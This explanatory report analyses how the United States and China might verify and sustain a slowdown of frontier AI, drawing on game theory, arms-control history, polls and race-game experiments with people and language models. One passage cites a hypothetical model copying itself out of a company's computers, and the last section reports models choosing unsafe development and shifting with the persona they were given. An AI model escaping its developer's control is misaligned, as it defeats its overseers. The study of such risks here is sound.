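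Each country's payoff is 2.5 from a joint pause and 1.0 from a race, but a country that cheats successfully during a pause gets 3.2. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development, and both get 1.0. A country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of discovery reaches about 32 per cent, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from keeping to the pause.

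How much monitoring this takes depends on the response window, the time a state has to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. In Gan's main example, the window closes when the follower overtakes the paused leader. The follower starts six months behind and, by the equation for a follower's progress, needs 12 months to catch up. Monitoring with a 32 per cent chance of uncovering a secret programme within those 12 months reduces each country's payoff by 0.86. That is less than the gain of 1.5, so both still do better with the agreement.

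If the window were half as long, monitoring would have to be twice as intense and cost twice as much. The cost reaches 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would be willing to pay for it.

### Why the time to respond runs out

During a pause, the time a follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks even if both countries obey the rules, because they keep adding chips while their models stay the same. A follower that starts cheating in the second year has more computing power than one that starts in the first month, so it would catch up faster.

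| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Is it less than the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time passes the critical value of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, neither side would agree to another round on the same terms. The gap between the follower's models and the leader's is no smaller than on the first day, so governments that tracked only that gap would have no warning of the problem.

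Several changes would move the date:

- If the two countries do equal amounts of safety research and verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Gan's simulation suggests that this would cut the remaining risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. A joint pause then becomes worth more, so cheating is less tempting and each side will pay more for monitoring.
- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then so little of the 36-month pause is left that a cheat could not catch up before it ended.
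- If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.
- If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, cooperation ends at month 10.9.
- If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, cooperation also ends at month 10.9.

Equal rivals have less time because neither has a lead for the other to close. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the original price, though they could at least begin at half the price.

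If the two countries are also equal in ability, whichever one cheats takes the lead immediately, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a country needs a 12-month lead to win, but it can't start if a six-month lead is enough.

These dates illustrate how the terms of an agreement interact and are not forecasts for a real treaty. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also a chosen number. The dates also depend heavily on the assumed risks. If the game uses the 80 per cent risk of catastrophe from the scenario behind Gan's other calculations, the leader would at first be too afraid of a race to respond to a breach. Its threat to respond becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

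In the game, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would still miss a secret programme 68 per cent of the time. It deters because the possible loss outweighs the gain. Even if the two countries spent their entire gain on monitoring at the start, they would catch a cheat in time in only about half of cases. A government that could not tolerate a single successful breach would want a higher detection rate. Both countries can also end up racing after they have signed.

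Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes. A government that fears for its lead might reject inspectors inside its companies, even if they cost little, because of what they could learn. Checks that reveal little would therefore make an agreement last longer, just as cheaper checks would.

Plan A, which calls for a five-year pause, deliberately lets other companies and countries reach the frontier so that no single one can dominate. But in the game, making rivals more alike leaves each less time to respond. To deal with the growing stock of chips, the plan would make the new data centres easy to destroy, so that if the deal broke down, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a slowdown without such a safeguard could end in a faster and more dangerous race, though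 it still considers a simple slowdown probably better than none.

### Models that rivals can't see

A state may miss a breach because the most capable models are not on the market. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can race, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances at a steady speed. In their model, there is no risk as long as the leading firm's models stay within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point a disaster may occur, which would end both firms' profits.

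Suppose profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms race, but safety research can keep up with only half that speed. If the firms slow down to match it, they give up 10 percentage points of growth a year. They are jointly better off slowing down if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 10 per cent a year.

A party to an agreement might still gain by racing while the others slow down. Fudenberg and Koh find that two competing firms race when risk is low, and that slowing down is the only stable outcome when risk is high. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes slowing down easier to sustain, because the firms give up less by doing it.

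Secrecy makes a lasting agreement harder to reach. Suppose a firm can hide a new model for three months. If it races while its rival keeps to the agreed half speed, it gains a lead worth a month and a half of full-speed work before the rival finds out. The longer the firm can hide its model, the larger the lead and the stronger the temptation to break the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies, but think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

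An agreement would have to cover internal models as well as released ones. Kokotajlo prefers continuous public logs to monthly inspections because a company could do a great deal between visits.

### Restraint by threat of sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that needs no inspectors. As Fudenberg and Koh summarise it, the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres could sustain cooperation between the United States and China. A state that came close to dominance would expect an attack and so hold back. Choussat and Khoja treat sabotage as a fallback if one side refuses inspections. Their examples include attacking chip suppliers, corrupting training data and damaging chips with malware.

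The main attraction of relying on threats to attack data centres is that neither government has to hand over secrets or trust the other's declaration. But a state still has to know when to attack. Without inspections, it would depend on spies, who might miss a real programme or mistake an ordinary one for a bid for dominance. The threat also encourages states to bury and scatter their data centres, which would make any later agreement to count chips harder to verify. And as Rendall and colleagues argue, an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war.

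Plan A tries to keep the threat while lowering the danger of war. One option is to build a switch into each new chip that would disable the chip unless it regularly received a code from the rival country. Another is to build American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's sites without attacking its home territory, and the operators would probably destroy the chips before the sites were seized. Asked whether Canadians would accept this, Kokotajlo said other countries could host the data centres instead, in return for money and influence.

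The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that a state would carry out the threat, because if the United States destroyed China's chips, China would destroy America's in return. The American economy would by then depend heavily on AI, so a Chinese government might gamble that the United States would tolerate a breach. Kokotajlo replies that carrying out the threat ought to bring serious harm in return, because states should not destroy data centres over a tariff, and that a government facing complete defeat would still accept that harm.

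Kokotajlo's reply works for an obvious bid for dominance, but a careful cheat would advance in smaller steps, none serious enough to justify an economic collapse. The threat also weakens each year as the economy relies more on AI. Similarly, an alarm in Gan's game deters only if the country that receives it would rather respond than wait. Sabotage is therefore more useful as protection against the collapse of an agreement than as a replacement for one.

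### What the developers proposed in November 2026

Developers have asked governments to prepare for a slowdown in AI development. Choussat and Khoja report that in July 2026 over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a call for an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the call. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the case again in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics suspect government intervention would mainly protect these companies from competition.

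On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI became more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while it improved security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

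The training delay is a real burden on Anthropic, but it slows the frontier very little. Smaller experiments continue, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The 14-day wait is more interesting as a template for an agreement because it restricts the use of internal models. Outsiders would need access to the company's records to confirm that Anthropic had waited.

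OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a common limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, developers would raise the limit over time but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each level. These levels resemble the thresholds that governments promised at Seoul but never set. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

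A single number would make a breach easier to define. But four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity is easy to manipulate and misses much of what makes a model capable. A limit on it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities in other ways. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on better measures. His objection is serious for an agreement between rivals because a developer could obey the limit and still build a much more dangerous model.

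Neither company can bind a Chinese developer or the American government. Their proposals could still prepare for an agreement if they produced measures and records that a foreign inspector could later use.

### Agreements that need less checking

Some useful steps require no foreign inspectors and little access to a rival's secrets. Each government could find out where its own chips are, which would make a later declaration more credible. Each could also require its developers to report internal models that pass certain tests. Both steps would be useful at home even if no treaty followed.

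Kokotajlo now thinks that Plan A should have begun with American regulation, followed by an invitation to China to match it. He suggests that frontier companies use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training, instead of about half for each. Inspectors can check such a broad division more easily than the purpose of a particular experiment. He guesses that this split would slow progress by roughly 25 to 50 per cent. He thinks Chinese developers would gain only a little ground, because so much of their progress comes from copying American work.

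Gan's simulations give some support to limits of this kind. When the leader alone devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to research and 25 per cent to safety throughout, the worldwide chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 41 per cent. The follower accounts for most of the remaining risk. This division of computing power is much stricter than Kokotajlo's, and most of its advantage over similar research limits comes from the extra safety work.

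Sharing safety research needs even less checking, because the other side can read the results and test them. In another of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for as long as it safely can, but the follower's systems remain dangerous until it reaches the final level of capability. The chance of catastrophe is 94 per cent. It falls to 47 per cent if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety as well as doing its own, slower research. Publishing the research would not be enough, since developers also have to use the methods. Under an agreement, both governments could therefore require certain safeguards at home and compare the results.

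The safety frameworks that companies and some governments already have could also be better coordinated. Most focus on preventing a disaster and include little about what different developers would do if prevention failed. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself. The frameworks have no clear trigger for such a case, and the companies might first discuss it during the emergency.

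Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and public agencies would file plans for a common list of scenarios. For each scenario, they would describe what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

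The proposal is for a single authority, but the United States and China could run separate registries that use the same scenarios and severity scale. The nuclear industry already has a standard scale for incidents, which lets officials in different countries understand a report without first negotiating what its terms mean. Much of each plan could stay confidential, because the two governments would need to exchange only the triggers and the planned responses.

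Such an exchange would also reveal where one company's framework depends on another's behaviour. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow a developer to relax its safeguards if a competitor passes a dangerous threshold without such safeguards. If several companies adopted this rule, one careless developer could lower the standard for all of them. Governments that had seen the plans could agree to treat the first such crossing as an emergency, before the other companies relaxed their own safeguards.

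## What past agreements, surveys and experiments suggest

Rival states have never tried to enforce a shared limit on frontier AI, so the evidence on whether they could is indirect. Past agreements show which limits rivals have accepted and followed. Surveys show how much support governments could expect at home, and experiments show how people behave when taking a risk would put them ahead of a competitor.

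### Why states rarely agree to limit weapons

Governments spent about 2.2 per cent of global output on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could save much of that money by limiting their weapons together, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also learn other things, and someone who checks a military base for banned missiles may find out how to attack it.

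For an agreement to work, inspections must expose cheating often enough to deter it. They must also leave the inspected state safe enough that its rival gains more from keeping the agreement than from using what the inspectors learned. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions.

The first condition gets harder to meet as a technology speeds up. Suppose an agreement makes two rivals 10 better off in total, and one of them could spend 1 a month on a secret weapons programme. Success would leave it 40 better off than the collapse of the agreement would. With a 10 per cent chance of success each month, a month of cheating is worth 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3. The other state can offer a reward of at most 10 for compliance, and would withdraw the reward if the programme succeeded or inspectors found it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, leaving out its small discount for delay, deterring cheating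 requires a combined monthly chance of success or discovery of at least 3 ÷ 10, or 30 per cent. Inspectors then need a 22 per cent chance of finding an unfinished programme each month. If the monthly chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, they need about 63 per cent.

More inspection is a problem only if it reveals secrets. If it revealed none, the model predicts that states would reach an agreement no matter how tempting it was to cheat.

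Coe and Vaynman test the theory on American efforts to disarm Iraq, the talks between the world wars and the Cold War. These rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but three chosen cases cannot show how often other causes prevent agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* identifies one such cause, unwillingness to make a deal. Both sides have to be open to a deal before inspections matter, and today they do not seem to be.

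### A missile treaty, battleships and bombers

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Satellites could not track these missiles because they moved on launchers, often at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and radar.

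The second round succeeded because negotiators found a check that revealed less. Inspectors would have access to only one missile factory. They would use a sensor there to tell whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without learning how the permitted ones worked. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the check was good enough. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

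Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on air forces failed because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and nobody outside could tell whether it was preparing to do so. Inspectors might have been able to tell, as they had in Germany after the First World War. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks were.

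A giant data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide during construction. Satellites can see it, so two governments might manage to limit the size of new sites without inspectors. What the chips do inside is much harder to observe, because the same building can serve customers or train a dangerous model, much as similar aircraft could carry passengers or bombs. One of the more promising ideas for verification is a computer that checks whether a developer has complied and reports only the result, as the sensor used under the INF Treaty did for missiles.

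Iraq's experience shows that a state may obstruct inspections for reasons other than hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran both his personal security and the concealment of weapons. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. If China kept inspectors out of an AI company that also worked for its security services, the United States could easily make the same mistake.

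### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the most successful environmental treaty, restricted a product with great civilian value. Governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, because these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Every UN member has since joined, and the treaty has eliminated about 99 per cent of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances.

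Under the Montreal Protocol, openness hardly conflicted with security. A government that reports how much refrigerant its factories make gives away no military secrets, and scientists can measure the gases in the air without entering the country. Researchers used such measurements to detect a serious breach, reporting in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

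That detection took about six years, a delay the ozone layer could withstand. A secret AI programme might become decisive within months, and it releases nothing that a foreign scientist could measure. CFC makers such as DuPont could also expect to sell substitutes, whereas a company that gives up its next frontier model has no equivalent substitute to sell, although older models would meet many customers' needs.

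The Montreal Protocol's incentives are easier to copy. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and paid for their transition through a fund. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal with a similar structure, called "Chips for Peace". Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict supplies of chips and other inputs to states that didn't join. This could attract states that need chips, but it would put less pressure on China, which already faces restrictions and is building its own supply.

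### Hotlines and notification agreements

Cold War rivals found it easier to agree on ways of talking to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Americans used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two countries signed an agreement to reduce the danger of incidents between their forces at sea. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, one in the US State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. The United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013.

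These are the closest precedents for the US–China incident channel of 2026, and they apply to it fairly well because they require no inspections. The risk reduction centres had a known office at each end, which the AI channel did not yet have when the two governments announced it. The centres came 24 years after the first hotline, so an early channel can be crude and still improve.

Hotlines and agreements to share military information have limits too. War on the Rocks reports that President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election, but by then Russian hackers had already stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia also stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. Even a sudden halt in reporting can be useful, because it warns neighbouring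 states. Nobody can count the wars that such arrangements prevented, so their effectiveness is hard to evaluate.

### How AI compares, and the trouble with the nuclear analogy

| Technology | Visibility | Main actors | Civilian value | Speed of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s | Easy to see in the dockyard | A few navies | Very little | Years to build each ship | Limits until the mid-1930s |
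| Military aircraft, 1920s and 1930s | Factories resembled civilian ones | The great powers | High | Fast | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Mobile, so inspectors were necessary | Two states | None | Years to develop each type | Treaty until 2019 |
| CFCs, 1987 | Measurable in the air | A few large producers | High, but with substitutes | Slow | Almost complete phase-out |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Large data centres visible, their work hidden | Two leading states and a small group of companies | Very high | New models every few months | No shared limits |

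The small number of actors seems to be the most promising condition for an AI agreement, since a deal between two governments would cover most frontier models. AI's civilian value and speed seem to be the biggest obstacles. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes civilian value as a general problem for arms control, because states want to restrain costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. The ban on INF missiles took away nothing that ordinary citizens used, whereas a limit on frontier models might delay new medicines.

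These differences explain most objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and lists critics' objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and companies do much of the research. Experts disagree more about its risks, and its development is faster and harder to predict. These are strong reasons not to expect a copy of a nuclear institution, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, to work the same way for AI.

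Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful because of the differences, which help to show what won't work. Nuclear diplomacy also offers a political lesson that doesn't depend on the technology. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to one work that Hatz reviews, it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much more successful. By then the two superpowers could destroy each other, and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

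China would probably see an agreement that froze the American lead in AI the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve an American advantage. The two governments might find it easier to start with dangers that neither wants to spread, such as models that help terrorists make biological weapons. Even a deal on these dangers would be awkward for China, because its developers release many of their models for anyone to download.

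Sharing safety methods does not easily solve the problem either. Hatz cites research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing more complex technologies required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. By the same logic, rivals could share a published test for AI models more easily than a safeguard built deep into a model.

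### What Americans say about slowing down

Most Americans want AI to slow down, though their answers depend on whether a question mentions the downsides. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

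The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (elbalad.news) adds that 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying in the lead, but 69 per cent also thought it important to keep competing with China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

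Two more polls asked people to choose between caution and winning. Fox News conducted one (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*), and YouGov conducted the other for two non-profits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and ReThink Media (China Review News Agency).

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
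| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | Should development of powerful AI pause for safety checks, slow down for them, keep its pace or speed up? | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% keep pace, 5% speed up |
| Fox News | December 2025; registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| YouGov | 10–14 September 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Work with China to reduce AI risks, or win the AI race as soon as possible? | 85% work with China |
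| Politico | September 2026 | Is it acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the danger? | Split |

The YouGov question didn't mention that the United States might lose its lead by cooperating. The Politico question did mention falling behind, and support for caution was much weaker. Still, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) put a similar trade-off to voters in April 2026, and a majority chose stricter rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults. Most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China, so a government could cite the survey to support either a slowdown or a race.

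Few polls ask about a treaty with inspectors, but one by the University of Maryland asked about something similar. After hearing arguments on both sides, 74 per cent of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons and an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 per cent in 2024. But a ban on a weapon is easier to support than a limit on something people use at work. An older poll by the partisan America's New Majority Project found that 74 per cent of respondents did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with AI limits. After respondents considered the threat of China leading in AI, the share who preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 per cent.

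### China, other countries and the experts

Far less is known about public opinion in China. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, a survey published by the Jamestown Foundation in 2024, had 1,028 responses from students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Eighty per cent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 85 per cent thought the government should regulate it. Students at two elite universities don't represent the country, but their answers show that people can be optimistic about AI and still want it regulated.

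A University College London survey found the Chinese public "strikingly positive" about AI, with fewer than one in ten worried that it would reduce job openings, according to the South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026). The survey does not show whether people in China would accept a slowdown agreed with the United States. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and 70 per cent said that AI needed regulation, which is much easier to support than giving up a lead.

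In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 international experts to rate 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after reading one another's reasons. The experts rated the severity of competition between developers or states at 3.49 out of 5, level with the most dangerous AI capabilities. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competition would lead to catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new steps. The definition of catastrophe included over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which is far short of human extinction.

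The experts estimated that, with practical safety measures in place, five risks would have a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and competition was not one of them. This is encouraging, but the scenario assumes that governments and companies adopt the measures, and competition is one of the main reasons they might not.

### Why public support may not change policy

In the early 1980s, polls regularly found that about seven in ten Americans wanted a joint nuclear weapons freeze with the Soviet Union. President Reagan opposed it, and the two countries never adopted one. Public pressure may have made him more eager to negotiate, but it did not determine what he negotiated.

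Voters can likewise favour an AI slowdown without choosing a candidate because of it, and the AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party better at handling AI. Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, yet he continued to oppose slowing down. A government can also satisfy part of the demand for safety with voluntary audits at home, as the White House did in September 2026, without changing its policy towards China. American public support would not be enough for an agreement, which would also need the backing of a Chinese government that voters cannot remove.

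Public opinion could matter more once leaders have negotiated an agreement. A president who wanted a treaty would know that a large majority of Americans liked the idea of working with China, but opponents would immediately warn of cheating, and most Americans already share that concern.

### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a simple race online. Players in pairs acted as companies and chose Safe or Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending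 the game.

The player in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie, but could then lose everything. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The table shows expected points in a nine-round game (the average length under these rules) and how often people chose Safe from the second round on.

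| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | People's Safe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 36% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 44% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 44% |

At the two higher risks, pairs did far better if both players always chose Safe, but people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The rules help explain why. A player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who never did, would win by half a step. Even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent, that single choice would carry only a 10 per cent risk, and the player could expect about 99 points instead of 59. A small breach could therefore bring a large gain, as it might under an AI agreement that punished only large breaches.

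Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction came true. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. In one of their analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after the rival had done so. This supports the view that racing is partly a problem of trust.

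The evidence for the claim in the study's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks only under some conditions, and the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers also looked for these patterns after seeing that their predictions had failed. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk people would have taken without one. The 10 per cent group joined later and included many more South Africans than the 60 per cent group, so the comparison between the two groups is less reliable too.

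The behaviour of 338 online players is limited evidence of how two governments would act, because the players risked only a few pounds, could not talk or sign an agreement, and their setbacks harmed no one else. War games add some of these missing features. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies. Facilitators repeatedly saw teams reach international agreements and then struggle to make them hold. These are the facilitators' impressions, not measured results, but they fit the historical record.

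### Language models playing the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people chose Safe 44 per cent of the time. The most cautious model, GPT-5-nano, chose it 83 per cent of the time, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 78 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 67 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 46 per cent, and the three Gemini models ranged from 17 to 27 per cent.

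The models also varied much less from game to game than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People's games included all eleven, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games followed one of three. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, while people's choices barely differed between the two.

Choosing Safe in this game is poor evidence that a model is safe, or even that it understood the rules. When the researchers tested a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected winnings correctly only 17 per cent. They did not report this test for the seven models in the main comparison.

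When researchers told models to act as executives with different appetites for risk, the models made Unsafe choices 50 to 98 percentage points more often under the boldest description than under the most cautious one. This matters more for governments that ask AI systems for strategic advice, because two rivals could put the same crisis to the same model and receive opposite advice if their officials described themselves differently.
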